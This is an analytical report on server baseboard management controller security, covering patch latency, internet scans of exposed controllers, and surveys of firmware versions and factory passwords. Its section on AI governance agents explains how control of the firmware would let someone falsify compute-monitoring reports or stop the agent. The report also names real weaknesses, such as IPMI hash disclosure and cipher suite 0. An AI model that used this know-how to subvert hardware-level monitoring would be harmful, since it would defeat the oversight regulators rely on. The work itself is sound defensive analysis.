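# Patch Delays and Firmware Security in Server Management Controllers, and What They Mean for AI Governance Software

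## What a baseboard management controller does and how its firmware is updated

A baseboard management controller (BMC) is a small separate computer on a server's motherboard. Administrators use it to manage the server remotely, even when the main processor is off or the operating system has crashed. Nearly all servers contain one or can take one, according to Rapid7's *A Penetration Tester's Guide to IPMI and BMCs*. Server makers sell them under their own brand names, such as HPE's iLO and Dell's iDRAC. Some proposals for governing AI hardware would run monitoring or enforcement software on these controllers because they are already installed. How far anyone could rely on such software depends on the controller's firmware, the built-in code that runs it, and on how quickly fixes arrive after someone finds a flaw.

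The BMC has its own processor, working memory, flash storage and user accounts, separate from those of the host (the main server). The server maker Supermicro uses ASPEED's AST2600 controller chip on its recent boards, with two ARM processor cores, 2 or 4 GB of memory and a one-gigabit network connection. According to Buildroot's *Aspeed AST2600 EVB*, an evaluation board for the same chip has separate flash devices for BMC firmware and host firmware. Many BMCs run Linux, but HPE's iLO 4 runs a real-time operating system called INTEGRITY.

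The BMC runs on standby power, so it starts as soon as the server has mains electricity, before any host firmware has run, and keeps running after the host shuts down. In *Lights Out*, a 2026 talk on the security of these controllers, Moore explains that only cutting the mains supply stops it. Reinstalling the server's operating system rewrites the host's disks but not the controller's flash, so malicious code in BMC firmware (an implant) survives the usual method of cleaning an infected machine.

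### What an administrator can do through it

A person who logs in to a BMC with full rights can:

- turn the server on or off, or reset it
- see its screen and use its keyboard and mouse remotely
- attach a virtual disc and start the server from it, which is enough to reinstall the operating system
- change boot settings and update firmware, including the BMC's own
- read temperatures, fan speeds, power draw and event logs

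Supermicro's controllers also monitor graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing, and can cap the server's power consumption.

Rapid7, a security company, compared access to the BMC with physical access to the host. The comparison is fair because an intruder could start the server from their own disc image and read or alter whatever is on its drives, unless encryption prevents it. NSA (2023) adds that attackers could use a BMC to disable the host's security features, including Secure Boot, which checks the software that a server loads at startup. Because administrators also manage large numbers of servers at once through these controllers, NVIDIA's *Analyzing Baseboard Management Controllers to Secure Data Center Infrastructure* warns that one compromised BMC could give an attacker lasting access to a whole fleet.

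### IPMI, Redfish and the network port

Management software can communicate with a BMC through two standard interfaces. The older one is the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI), whose commands are compact messages that use numeric codes for sensors, events and actions. In February 2004, Dell, HP, Intel and NEC announced IPMI 2.0, which added new authentication and encryption methods and network access to the server's text console (Intel, 2004).

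The IPMI 2.0 login procedure has a serious weakness, which the researcher Dan Farmer made public in 2013. The controller sends out a value computed from the account's password before the person logging in has proved their identity, so an attacker can collect that value and test password guesses against it offline. The specification requires this step, so a server maker cannot remove it and still conform. Rapid7 saw no easy remedy other than moving all BMCs onto a separate network.

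Redfish, the newer interface, works like an ordinary web service. It receives requests over HTTPS and returns data in JSON, a text format that most programming languages can read. The *Redfish White Paper* (2016) from DMTF, the industry association that maintains the standard, gives the reasons for replacing IPMI. Each server maker had added its own extensions, so customers with servers from several makers could count on little more than power control, temperature readings and a text console. The older tools also no longer met those customers' security requirements. In Intel's *Joint Message from the IPMI Promoters* (2020), the companies behind IPMI said they planned no further updates to it and pointed to Redfish as an alternative.

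Supermicro's controllers still support IPMI alongside Redfish, and an operator who adopts Redfish but leaves IPMI switched on remains exposed to IPMI's password weakness. HPE's *Why is Redfish different from other REST APIs* explains that the Redfish service is an inseparable part of the controller's firmware, so fixing a flaw in that service normally requires a BMC firmware update.

The physical connection matters as much as the protocol. A BMC with a dedicated management port has its own cable and switch port, so the operator can connect it to a management network reserved for BMCs and kept apart from ordinary traffic. A BMC with a shared port sends and receives through the host's network card, so both use one cable and one switch port, and the access rules on that port were probably written with the server in mind. Operators can still separate the traffic by giving the BMC its own virtual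 network (VLAN), as Supermicro's *IPMI white paper* recommends, but they have to set that up. Moore points out that the same chip supports both arrangements and that an IPMI command can switch between them, so a network diagram showing dedicated ports is weak evidence of how each server is connected.

### How a fix reaches a controller

Server makers often build their BMC firmware on code from a supplier, such as the open-source project OpenBMC or AMI, which sells the MegaRAC product line. The supplier's code includes components from elsewhere, such as the encryption library OpenSSL. When someone reports a flaw in the shared code, the supplier fixes it and passes the new version on to its customers.

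The owner of a server usually cannot install that version directly. Motherboards differ in their sensors, fans and power circuits, so engineers have to adapt the generic code to each of them. AMI's *MegaRAC Development Kit for the AST2600 BMC* includes a board of sample sensors on which developers can practise this. Instead, the server maker merges the correction into its own firmware, tests the result on the models it still supports, signs it and publishes it. A maker with many models may finish some long before others, and may decide that updating the oldest is not worth the effort.

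DMTF's *Redfish Firmware Update White Paper* (2024) describes how the operator then applies the update. The operator either sends the firmware image to the BMC or gives it an address from which to download the image. The BMC verifies the image. If the update is for another component, the BMC may pass the image to that component, which verifies it again. The new firmware is then installed and finally activated, which is when it starts running.

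New firmware may not take effect until the BMC itself is reset. Under the IPMI specification, which Intel publishes, a hard reset of the system does not reset the BMC, so a controller may still be running the old code after an operator installs new firmware and reboots the server. Redfish lets operators choose whether an update takes effect immediately, at the next reset, or within a maintenance window. It also lists the active firmware versions, which operators can check after an update.

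These steps are not difficult on one server, but with ten thousand servers of various makes and ages, somebody has to match each machine to the right firmware image, schedule the updates and follow up on failures. The US cybersecurity agency CISA (2023) observed that organisations often overlook BMC firmware updates, along with credentials and network separation.

### Patch latency

Patch latency is the time from the disclosure of a flaw to the installation of a working fix on a given controller. It is the sum of three intervals:

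L = S + M + O

S is the time from disclosure until the firmware supplier provides corrected code. M is the time from then until the server maker releases updated firmware for the model in question. O is the time from that release until the operator has installed the firmware and the controller is running it.

In a hypothetical case, a flaw becomes public on day 0 and the supplier publishes corrected code on day 14. The server maker releases firmware for one of its models on day 74. The operator, who updates controllers once a quarter, installs it on day 150 and restarts the controller on day 155. The latency is 155 days, of which the supplier accounts for 14, the server maker for 60 and the operator for 81. If the operator had installed the firmware and restarted the controller on the day it was released, the latency would still have been 74 days. A study that measured from the server maker's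 release would record 81 days and leave out the first 74.

S can be negative, because researchers often report a flaw privately and publish only once the supplier has a fix. If the supplier in this example had finished its code 30 days before disclosure and the other two intervals had stayed the same, the latency would have been −30 + 60 + 81 = 111 days. A server maker that has stopped supporting a model may never release the fix, in which case the latency has no end, however diligent the operator is.

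Patch latency is measured for a single controller. Two servers in the same rack can have the same flaw from the same supplier but very different latencies, because different companies made the servers. An average for a data centre can hide a group of machines that have no fix.

### Exposed, outdated, exploitable, compromised

Reports on BMC security measure problems in several ways that are easy to confuse. A controller can be in any of the four conditions below without being in all of them, and evidence of one is often poor evidence of another.

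A controller is exposed to a network if it responds to requests from that network, so a BMC that is unreachable from the internet may still be exposed to every machine on the company's internal network. Shadowserver, an organisation that scans the internet for insecure devices, counts a host as exposed if its IPMI port is reachable from the public internet. An exposed controller can be otherwise sound, with current firmware, IPMI switched off, a strong password and no flaw that anyone knows how to exploit. In Moore's 2026 scan, about two in five of the internet hosts that answered IPMI did not return the password-derived value, though they may have had other flaws.

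A controller can run outdated firmware without missing any security fix, because Supermicro's updates add features as well as fixes. For example, if a release corrected only fan control, skipping it would not make the controller easier to attack. Version numbers are often used as evidence because they are comparatively easy to collect, but somebody still has to work out which flaws each version contains and whether the affected service is switched on.

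A controller is exploitable if an attacker in a realistic position could use a flaw or a setting to take control of it. Even a fully updated controller that no outside network can reach may be exploitable. On many servers, an administrator of the host's operating system can create a BMC account through the internal connection between host and controller, without knowing any BMC password. Moore found that OpenBMC grants full rights over this connection by default, with an optional filter to restrict it. Updating the firmware does not remove this access if the maker considers it a feature.

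A controller is compromised when someone without authority has already gained control of it. The other three conditions make this more likely, but it can happen without them. For example, a thief who takes an administrator's password from a laptop can log in through the management network without a software flaw or old firmware. Compromise is also the hardest of the four conditions to observe from outside. iLOBleed, an implant that the security company Amnpardaz reported in 2021 on HPE's iLO 4 controllers, simulated the firmware upgrade and stayed in place. An administrator who checked the version number after such an upgrade would have been relying only on what the compromised controller reported.

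### A governance agent on a controller

A governance agent is software on a BMC that would report on how the server's AI hardware is used, or enforce rules about that use. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, divide what a government might want to verify into where the chips are, who uses them and what the computing is for. An agent might contribute evidence on some of this. It could record the power and GPU readings that the controller already collects, sign them and send them to a regulator. If a rule required it, the agent could also cap the server's power or shut the server down. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from, say, climate simulation. A more basic problem is that the agent would depend on the BMC's firmware to start it, supply its sensor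 readings, carry its messages and probably store its signing keys. Anyone who controlled the firmware could therefore falsify the readings or stop the agent, and with access to the keys could send convincing reports in its place. Attestation, which uses a signed statement rooted in hardware to identify the firmware a device has loaded, might reveal that someone had replaced the firmware, but it would not repair a known flaw in a genuine version. That repair would have to wait for the same supplier, server maker and operator as any other fix to the controller's firmware.

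## Internet scans of exposed controllers, 2013 to 2026

Several groups of researchers have counted the BMCs that respond from the public internet. Their totals range from about 35,000 to about 300,000, largely because they counted different things. Anyone can try passwords on an exposed controller, or try a new flaw after learning of it. Supermicro's own security guide tells customers not to expose a BMC to the internet, so the counts also give a rough idea of how often operators fail to follow such advice, knowingly or not.

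### How researchers find and identify a controller

A scanner sends a short request to a numbered port, which corresponds to one service on a machine, and records any response. IPMI uses port 623. A BMC's web pages and Redfish service normally use port 443, like any encrypted website. Some researchers try a port on every public address. Others first look for likely devices in Shodan, a search engine that continuously scans the internet and stores the responses, and then contact only those addresses.

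A response on a port is weak evidence of what kind of device sent it. Moore searched Shodan for a port that one brand of serial-port equipment uses and got 10,400 records. Adding the name of the brand's software to the search left 511, all of them genuine.

Researchers therefore look for more distinctive features. A BMC's default certificate, the file its web server presents to identify itself, often names the product, and the title of the login page may too. Many controllers also return a sixteen-byte identifier over IPMI without requiring a login. Dell's contains the word DELL and the server's service tag, while Supermicro's can reveal the generation of the motherboard. These methods work poorly on a controller whose owner has replaced the certificate and turned off IPMI, so scans are more likely to miss carefully configured controllers.

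### The 2013 counts

Anthony Bonkoski, Russ Bielawski and J. Alex Halderman of the University of Michigan carried out an early census of exposed controllers. On 7 May 2013 they contacted every public address with ZMap, then a new tool for scanning the whole internet, and downloaded the certificate of every web server that answered over HTTPS. They searched these for the default certificates of three makers, Supermicro, Dell and HP. Supermicro's were easy to recognise because each contained one of two email addresses, at Supermicro or at its firmware supplier, ATEN. They also looked at some of the login pages to check for false matches. Bonkoski and Halderman (2013) put the total at more than 100,000 in the slides for their paper, *Illuminating the Security Issues with Lights-Out Server Management*.

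That was probably an undercount. The method could not detect controllers from other makers, such as Lenovo and Oracle, or any whose owner had installed a different certificate.

The group had also found a serious flaw in the web login of Supermicro's firmware. In what they called a cursory check of the 64 firmware images then on Supermicro's website, 30 images, for 135 models, appeared to have the flaw. According to Moore's summary of the census, roughly 40% of the exposed controllers were vulnerable.

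In a November notice about flaws in Supermicro's firmware, Rapid7 (2013) reported more than 35,000 Supermicro IPMI interfaces on the public internet. Supermicro had already released a firmware version that seemed to fix many of the flaws, but Rapid7 still advised owners to disconnect the interface from untrusted networks.

Dark Reading's *Researcher HD Moore so far has discovered around 300,000 servers online* reported that more than 100,000 of the machines found by Moore, then Rapid7's chief research officer, had at least one of six known flaws. The Michigan census, which covered three makers, had found about a third of Moore's total. In 2013, the reported number of exposed controllers was therefore 35,000, 100,000 or 300,000, depending on the source.

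### Lava's count of IPMI hosts

In May 2026 the security company Lava used Shodan to look for controllers that answered on port 623, and counted 36,872 as of 6 May. According to Help Net Security's *Exposed BMCs hand out password hashes before login* (2026), 24,650 of these, about two-thirds, returned a password-derived value before login. This is the IPMI 2.0 weakness that Dan Farmer made public in 2013. More than half of the controllers that responded were made by Supermicro, and more than 14,000 of the exposed addresses were in the United States.

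Lava also checked how many of the returned values matched a weak or common password. It found matches for 6,240 controllers that responded to an empty username and 2,340 that responded to an ordinary account name such as ADMIN or root. Everywan, a Spanish hosting company, adds the two figures in its post *There is another computer inside your server* to get 8,580 controllers, about a third of those that disclosed anything. BTW Media warns against combining them because they describe different kinds of account, and a controller with both would count twice. It also points out that a match means only that a password fits the returned value. A match does not show that anybody logged in or that the account had useful rights.

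Two of the controllers managed AI hardware. They were at neighbouring addresses at a US company that rents out whole GPU servers. The company's published policy permits security tests of its internet-facing systems. Both servers had a current Supermicro board, the X13DEM. Lava recovered a password for each, and both passwords had the format of the factory password that Supermicro prints on a chassis sticker. The researchers did not log in. They told the provider the same day, and it closed the exposure.

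Since November 2019, Supermicro has given each new server its own default password of ten capital letters, instead of using one default for every machine. Lava estimated that a server with eight GPUs could try all of the roughly 141 trillion possible passwords in about an hour. When Lava contacted the company in June, Supermicro accepted that the scenario was plausible and repeated its advice to change factory passwords during setup. It also said it would consider longer passwords, or a wider range of characters, for future hardware. Lava's findings show that a recent AI server can be on the public internet with its factory password unchanged, even at a company that takes security seriously enough to invite testing. They cover only two servers at one provider, so they can't establish how common the problem is among GPU companies.

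Lava also reported about 60 previously unseen addresses a day with IPMI exposed between May and July. Everywan takes this as a sign that people are still installing servers with the management port plugged into the wrong network. That may well explain many of the addresses, but an internet provider can also give an old controller a new address, which a scanner would record as new. At 60 a day, twelve weeks would add about 5,000 addresses, or 14% of the May total. The total grew only if fewer addresses than that disappeared over the same period.

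### Moore's scan of all management interfaces

Moore's 2026 scan was broader than Lava's. It looked for any kind of remote-management equipment, through any of the interfaces such equipment commonly offers. runZero, the network-security company that published the work, lists two presentations of it in *Lights Out BMC Research*, at the Black Hat and DEF CON conferences in August 2026. Both are titled *Lights Out*, but their slides and some of their numbers differ.

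According to the Black Hat slides, Moore ran 79 Shodan searches, one for each class of device, and merged the results into a list of 170,869 addresses. Moore's DEF CON slides also mention a scan of the IPv4 internet for IPMI as a source of public data. The scanner tried 63 ports on each address and sent a few IPMI requests that need no login. In all, 126,151 hosts answered.

A table in the Black Hat slides, "External Out-of-Band Devices by Type", divides them up as follows:

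| Type of device | Hosts | Share |
|---|---:|---:|
| BMC | 83,659 | 66.3% |
| Decoy | 27,796 | 22.0% |
| Unclassified | 6,754 | 5.4% |
| Serial console server | 6,345 | 5.0% |
| Other management hardware | 1,597 | 1.3% |

The figure of 126,151 includes hosts that were not BMCs. More than a fifth were honeypots, which are decoy machines that imitate a vulnerable device so that their owners can watch what attackers do.

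Moore used nine rules to recognise decoys. One flagged any device whose certificate contained the word "honeypot", and another flagged any address that appeared to be two different makes of BMC at once. A third flagged any device with twelve or more open ports, because the real devices had between one and eleven. Moore dropped two other rules after testing showed that they also flagged real devices sharing an address behind a data centre's gateway. The total of 27,796 decoys is therefore an estimate, which probably includes a few real controllers and misses some of the more convincing decoys.

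The scanner also recorded that Redfish answered on 84,765 hosts and IPMI on 40,634, so an operator who has switched off IPMI may still have a controller on the internet. Of the hosts that answered IPMI, 24,129 (59.4%) returned the password-derived value.

Moore then estimated how many of the devices an attacker could take over without a password. The Black Hat slides put the number at 2,481, or 2.0% of the public devices, using flaws known before this research, and at 28,785, or 22.9%, using the flaws Moore's team had just found. The DEF CON slides, which also count default and weak passwords, show the share rising from 8% to 21%. Both increases came from new knowledge about the same machines, so an exposed controller that appears safe in one year's scan can become exploitable when somebody publishes a flaw, even if the controller hasn't changed.

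### Why the 2026 totals differ

Lava's count of 36,872 is lower than Moore's 83,659 mainly because Lava counted only controllers that answered IPMI. The comparable number in Moore's scan is 40,634, about 10% higher than Lava's. The rest of the gap consists mostly of controllers that Moore found through their web pages or Redfish.

| Study | Date | What the researchers counted | Total |
|---|---|---|---:|
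| Bonkoski and Halderman | May 2013 | default certificates from three makers | over 100,000 |
| Rapid7 | November 2013 | Supermicro IPMI interfaces | over 35,000 |
| Lava | May 2026 | hosts answering IPMI | 36,872 |
| Moore | August 2026 | hosts answering IPMI | 40,634 |
| Moore | August 2026 | BMCs found through any interface | 83,659 |

The number of hosts that answer an IPMI scan depends on which request the scan sends. In Moore's scan, 37,550 hosts answered the simplest request, which only checks whether a device is present. A request for the login methods the controller supports got 36,400 answers, and a request for the device's model details got 900. A scan that sent only the last request would have missed most of the hosts.

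The target lists also differ. Lava relied on Shodan's records of port 623. Moore searched Shodan for many kinds of device and then contacted each address on many ports, which could find an IPMI service that Shodan had not recorded. Because both studies used Shodan, their similar IPMI totals are not fully independent, and both may have missed controllers that Shodan's scanners never reached.

Lava's study may also differ from Moore's in how it handled decoys. If Moore had counted every decoy as a real controller, his BMC total would have been 111,455, a third too high. Neither Help Net Security nor BTW Media mentions a filter for decoys in Lava's study. If Lava did not use one, some of its 36,872 controllers are decoys, and some of the weak passwords may have been planted as bait.

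Moore kept the decoys in the denominator when calculating percentages for the public internet, which lowers those percentages. The 24,129 hosts that returned a password-derived value are 19% of everything that answered, about 25% of what remains without the decoys, and 59% of the hosts that answered IPMI.

Moore's totals also vary. Another table in the Black Hat slides, "External vs Internal Exposure", lists 125,430 devices on the public internet and 82,455 BMCs, both close to the numbers in the table of device types. But it lists 50,945 hosts answering IPMI, a quarter more than the 40,634 on other slides. Of those 50,945 hosts, 23,288 (46%) returned the password-derived value, compared with 59% elsewhere in the presentation. The slides do not explain the difference.

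Publicity for the talk gave other versions of the figures. runZero's *Join Us At Hacker Summer Camp*, an announcement of its conference events, advertised a scan of more than 140,000 devices in which three out of four internet-facing IPMI hosts leaked "passwords and system data". TechRadar's *Buggy microcontrollers making up some of the world's most important servers* reported 86,000 exposed BMCs.

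The most consistent result is the number of controllers that disclose password-derived data. Lava found 24,650, and Moore's two tables list 24,129 and 23,288, a spread of less than 6%. As a percentage of hosts that answer IPMI, the results range from 46% to 67% because the researchers' counts of those hosts differ much more. For most purposes, "about 24,000 controllers" is a safer summary of the 2026 evidence than any of the percentages.

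Internet exposure of IPMI has probably fallen since 2013. Lava's total for all makers in 2026 is barely larger than Rapid7's for Supermicro alone in 2013, and far below the 300,000 in Moore's early scan. The evidence of a fall is weaker for BMCs as a whole. Moore's 83,659 is lower than the Michigan group's 100,000, but the Michigan group counted only three makers and searched every address, while Moore included many more makers and worked largely from a list. Shadowserver tracks exposed IPMI hosts on a public dashboard, and repeated counts by one organisation show the trend better than two studies with different methods.

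### A flaw that firmware updates do not remove

The password disclosure is listed as CVE-2013-4786 in CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws. It is part of the IPMI 2.0 login procedure, unlike most flaws in the catalogue, which are mistakes that a programmer can correct.

The administrator's software uses the password-derived value to check that it has reached the right controller, and it cannot finish logging in without that value. If a server's firmware withheld it, standard IPMI tools would stop working with that server. Everywan quotes Dell as saying that there is no patch because this is "an inherent problem with the specification for IPMI v2.0".

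The same design requires an IPMI controller to store passwords in a form it can recover, because it needs the original password to compute the value. A well-designed website stores only a scrambled version of each password, which it cannot turn back into the original.

Dan Farmer mentioned on his web page *In Which I Savagely Impugn the Honor and Monoculture of IPMI* that some vendors had non-standard methods meant to prevent the disclosure, but he did not know whether they worked. These methods might explain some of the hosts in Moore's scan that answered IPMI without returning the value.

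Another explanation is that the scanner did not try the right account name. NVIDIA's security team confirmed that the BMC firmware it examined still had the flaw, and noted that an attacker needs a valid username to exploit it. Some controllers do not respond to unrecognised names. A scan that tries common names will therefore miss controllers whose owners chose unusual ones, so the figure of about 24,000 is more likely too low than too high.

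No patch will ever fix this flaw, so its patch latency has no end. An operator can still deal with it in an afternoon by switching IPMI off, where the server allows it, or by blocking port 623 at the edge of the network, although blocking the port does not protect against anyone already inside. A long random password also helps, because the disclosed value is of little use to someone who cannot guess the password behind it. None of these measures changes the firmware version, so an auditor who looked only at version numbers could not tell a protected controller from an unprotected one.

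The authentication-off setting, cipher suite 0, came to public attention in the same year. Cipher suites are numbered sets of security methods, and the two sides agree on one when software opens an IPMI session. US-CERT's *Risks of Using the Intelligent Platform Management Interface (IPMI)* (2013), a US government alert, warned that many devices had cipher suite 0 on by default and told operators to disable it. In Moore's 2026 scan, only 697 hosts completed a session using cipher suite 0, or 1.7% of those that answered IPMI.

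Of the hosts that answered IPMI, 20,017 (nearly half) still listed cipher suite 0 among the methods they offered. A study based on those lists would have reported a problem almost thirty times as large as Moore found by testing cipher suite 0. The controllers may offer the option but then refuse to open the session.

Some operators leave a weakness in place even when the remedy is simple. In Moore's results for a third weakness from 2013, 7,614 hosts, or 18.7% of those that answered IPMI, still accepted a login with an empty username, which is also a setting that an operator can turn off. Some of these logins may carry no rights, and Moore's scanner does not test for that by default. Even so, the results do not fit so well with the explanation that operators and makers fix what they can, and that the password disclosure persists only because they cannot fix it.

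### Controllers that internet scans cannot count

None of these studies can determine what share of the world's BMCs is exposed, because an internet scan finds only the BMCs that respond, not all those in use. Moore's 83,659 would be 0.8% of the total if there were ten million BMCs, and less than 0.1% if there were a hundred million. The scans also can't show what share of each maker's BMCs is exposed. Supermicro's majority in Lava's results might mean that its customers are more careless, or that it has sold many servers to hosting companies, which often give their customers remote access.

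A public address also doesn't always correspond to one server. BTW Media notes that an address can be reassigned, lead to several machines or disappear soon after a scan. Scans normally can't show who controls a machine either, although Lava found one HPE login page that displayed a ransom demand.

The larger omission is the controllers on closed networks, where a well-run data centre would keep all of its BMCs. A scanner on the internet cannot contact them, so it cannot record their firmware or passwords, or whether IPMI is switched on. They may be in no better condition than the exposed ones, because an operator who trusts the network to keep strangers out has less reason to change a factory password or install an update. Moore also describes "strong survivor bias" in the internet figures. Someone may soon attack a controller with an obvious weakness on the public internet, leading its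 owner to take it offline, whereas the same controller could run undisturbed for years on an internal network. In runZero's sample of corporate networks, an attacker could take over a larger share of devices without a password than on the internet, though part of the difference arises because the internal sample contained no decoys.

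## Firmware versions and passwords found on deployed controllers

Far more researchers have counted deployed controllers than have examined their firmware and passwords. The best evidence on firmware versions covers only one maker, HPE, and the best evidence on controllers inside companies comes from a single scan in 2026.

### HPE controllers in 2022

After Amnpardaz reported the iLOBleed implant in December 2021, several security researchers searched the internet for HPE's iLO controllers. Kopriva (2022) reported one of these searches in *Over 20 thousand servers have their iLO interfaces exposed to the internet*, on the SANS Internet Storm Center website. Kopriva searched Shodan for the icons that iLO login pages display in a browser tab and found 22,120 addresses. Of these, 84 belonged to the first generation of iLO and 567 to the second. The other 21,469 were a mix of iLO 3, 4 and 5,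 which shared an icon.

Kopriva then looked at the firmware versions of some of these controllers. In iLO 4 version 2.53, HPE had fixed CVE-2017-12542, a flaw rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity that let an attacker bypass the login. More than four years later, Kopriva still found "a significant number" of iLO 4 controllers on lower versions, some much lower. Old firmware was easy to find, but the share of iLO 4 controllers running it can't be calculated, because the article doesn't give a count and the shared icon leaves the total number of iLO 4 controllers unknown.

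Eclypsium's *The iLOBleed Implant* reported a smaller count, also from Shodan, of 7,799 exposed controllers. The security company saw this as further evidence that BMC firmware "is rarely updated". But it broke the count down by controller generation, with 5,126 iLO 4, 2,322 iLO 3 and 351 others. HPE's Gen8 and Gen9 servers have iLO 4 and its Gen10 servers have iLO 5, and a firmware update can't change the generation. An exposed controller in a Gen9 server would still be among the 5,126 even if its owner had installed every update. The numbers are therefore good evidence that most of the exposed HPE servers were old, but weaker evidence that their owners had failed to update them.

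Both surveys also relied on the version number that each controller reported, which iLOBleed could falsify. Eclypsium reproduced a picture of an infected controller that reported version 2.55 but still had the login page of version 2.30. A survey would have recorded that controller as having the 2017 fix. Infected controllers were probably too few to change the totals much.

Kopriva sent the findings to incident-response teams around the world. About two weeks after the original search, the same searches returned 21,523 addresses, 597 (2.7%) fewer than before. Kopriva thought the warnings had done some good. Hulshof reports in the case report *DIVD-2021-00039* that volunteers at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure had also been notifying owners of exposed iLO controllers since 7 January 2022. Together, the two campaigns had at most a small effect in the first few weeks.

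### Controllers inside company networks

Newer counts of firmware versions are scarce, but Moore's team tested many controllers for specific flaws in 2026. The team scanned the internet and also collected results from the same tests for 130,448 devices inside company networks, all but 18 of which were BMCs.

An attacker on the same network could have taken over 10,776 of the devices (8.3%) without a password, using flaws that were public before this research. This is the closest available figure to a rate of serious unpatched flaws, but it may include some controllers that had a dangerous setting instead of old firmware. For example, 1,576 devices in the sample completed an IPMI session with authentication switched off. The figure also leaves out controllers whose old firmware has only flaws that require a login or that the scanner could not detect from outside.

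When Moore added the team's newly discovered flaws, the number rose to 38,119, or 29.2%. Nobody had told the owners of the additional 27,343 controllers about these flaws, so they had not been slow to install a fix. In an email quoted by the technology news site TechSpot, Moore called BMCs an "under-monitored, under-patched parallel attack surface". The sample partly supports "under-patched", but the new flaws added about two and a half times as many controllers as the known flaws had accounted for. A company whose controllers resembled this sample could have fixed every publicly known flaw and still left at least a fifth of its controllers open to takeover.

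Another 2013 problem was much more common than either. On 61,817 devices (47.4% of the sample and 85% of those that answered IPMI), the IPMI login procedure disclosed data derived from passwords. Moore did not count this disclosure as a takeover.

Moore's DEF CON slides use a wider definition that also counts default and weak passwords. By that definition, the share inside companies rose from 12% to 30% after the new findings. The gap between the two definitions narrowed from about four percentage points to one, perhaps because many controllers with poor passwords also had one of the new flaws.

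### Are exposed controllers in better condition?

The rates Moore published for the internet are lower than those for company networks. Moore attributes the difference to survivor bias, but decoys also lower the internet rates. The scanner skipped the remaining tests once it recognised a decoy, so every decoy counted as a device without a flaw.

The last column below shows the estimated effect of the decoys by subtracting all 27,796 of them from the number of internet devices and leaving everything else unchanged.

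| Result | Company networks | Internet, as published | Internet, without decoys |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Takeover without a password, known flaws | 8.3% | 2.0% | 2.5% |
| Takeover without a password, known and new flaws | 29.2% | 22.9% | 29.5% |
| Disclosed password-derived data | 47.4% | 18.6% | 23.9% |
| Accepted a login with an empty username | 2.5% | 6.0% | 7.7% |

Without the decoys, the gap in the second row disappears, but company controllers are still more than three times as likely to have a known flaw. Survivor bias would produce roughly this pattern, because attackers could exploit known flaws and owners could react to them, but neither could act on flaws that nobody had found yet.

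The bottom row doesn't fit the survivor bias explanation. Trying the empty-username login takes no skill, so survivor bias should have removed it from the internet more thoroughly than almost anything else, yet it was about three times as common there as inside companies. Attackers may not bother with the logins that carry no rights. The wider definition in the DEF CON slides also narrows the gap, even though attackers know about weak passwords too. Before the new findings, that definition gives 12% for company networks and 8% for the internet, or about 10% for the internet if decoys made up the same share of the total.

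Different equipment could explain much of the remaining difference. Of the password-derived values that Moore's team collected inside companies, 99.5% used the HMAC-SHA1 algorithm. Only 11.1% of those collected on the internet did, and most used HMAC-MD5. The algorithm depends on the controller and its settings, and possibly on how the scanner made its request, so the two groups probably contain different makes and models. A company network full of older HPE servers and a hosting provider full of Supermicro servers would have different flaws even if nobody had attacked either. A fairer test of survivor bias would compare the same models on both kinds of network, or follow the same exposed controllers for several years.

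According to TechSpot, 54% of more than 86,000 BMCs exposed to the internet had at least one critical flaw, and as many as 75,000 had the IPMI password weakness. The 75,000 figure is about three times as high as the one in Moore's slides, so the two must have been counted differently. TechSpot's figures for company networks, nearly 29% of 126,761 controllers, are close to those in the slides.

The comparison gives little reason to think that controllers on a closed network are better maintained. For known flaws they appear to be worse.

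### Whose controllers are in the sample

Moore describes the company data as a "corporate inventory" in one set of slides and as an "Anonymized Sample" in the other. Neither set gives the number of companies, their industries, their countries or the method used to select them.

The BMC sample most likely came from customers of runZero, which sells software that finds and lists the devices on a network. The company said that the series of research reports it launched in 2024 drew on hundreds of enterprise networks. If the BMC sample came from those networks, it represents companies that pay for an inventory of their equipment. They may take security more seriously than most, or they may have bought the software because they had lost track of what they owned, so it's hard to say which way this would bias the results. runZero also has a commercial interest in showing that customers have dangerous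 devices they don't know about, although it has released the scanner so that others can repeat the tests on their own networks.

An inventory tool can record only the devices it can reach. It would miss a controller on a well-separated management network unless the company had also run a scanner inside that network. The sample may therefore overrepresent controllers that share a network with ordinary computers, which are also the ones an intruder would reach first.

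A few large companies could also dominate the totals. If one company owned 20,000 identical servers, a single decision about updates would move the overall rate by up to 15 percentage points. The 130,448 devices are therefore not independent observations, and a margin of error calculated as if they were would be much too narrow.

For AI governance, the most important omission is large data-centre operators, which the published results do not separate from other companies. The results also do not separate AI servers from other servers. A researcher at Eclypsium said in an interview that organisations with many BMCs "usually are careful", which is plausible because they have specialist staff and automated updates, but this is one person's impression. The 8.3% and 29.2% figures are best read as results for a large collection of ordinary corporate servers. Anyone applying them to a GPU cluster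 needs a reason to think the cluster is similar.

### Factory passwords on 694 HPE controllers

HPE gives each server its own factory password and prints it on a tag attached to the machine. This is safer than using one password for every server, but only if the password is hard to guess.

Moore's team found 694 HPE controllers in service that still had their factory passwords. They belonged to 84 organisations at 100 sites, and all but six were on internal networks. The table compares them with the HPE controllers that disclosed password-derived data for the administrator account.

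| Generation | Disclosed administrator data | Still on factory password | Share |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| iLO 4 | 7,816 | 669 | 8.6% |
| iLO 5 | 4,185 | 1 | 0.02% |
| iLO 6 | 2,342 | 0 | 0% |
| Older or unidentified | 236 | 24 | 10.2% |

The large difference between iLO 4 and the newer generations may not reflect a real improvement. HPE has used two formats for its factory passwords, and the team completed its search for only one of them. Moore warns that the newer controllers mostly use the other format, where a zero means that nobody has looked. The total of 694 is therefore a minimum, and the results for iLO 5 and iLO 6 provide almost no evidence about their owners' password habits.

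Administrators sometimes choose passwords that look like factory ones, so Moore checked for this. Of the 686 different passwords, 679 appeared on only one controller, whereas an organisation that sets its own password tends to use it on many machines. The factory format also accounted for 17.2% of the passwords the team recovered from HPE controllers and only 0.22% of those from other makers. Moore had already removed 18 controllers whose passwords looked like dates or repeated patterns. The identification of factory passwords seems sound, though a few mistakes may remain.

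Of the 694 controllers with factory passwords, 490 were in blade servers, which are thin servers that slide into a shared enclosure. Moore's explanation is that administrators set up blades through the enclosure, so they may never log in to each controller or need to change its password. This is reasonable, but it would be better supported by a figure for how many of the controllers that did not have factory passwords were also in blades. It suggests that tools for managing servers in bulk make factory passwords easier to miss, because administrators no longer need to log in to each controller.

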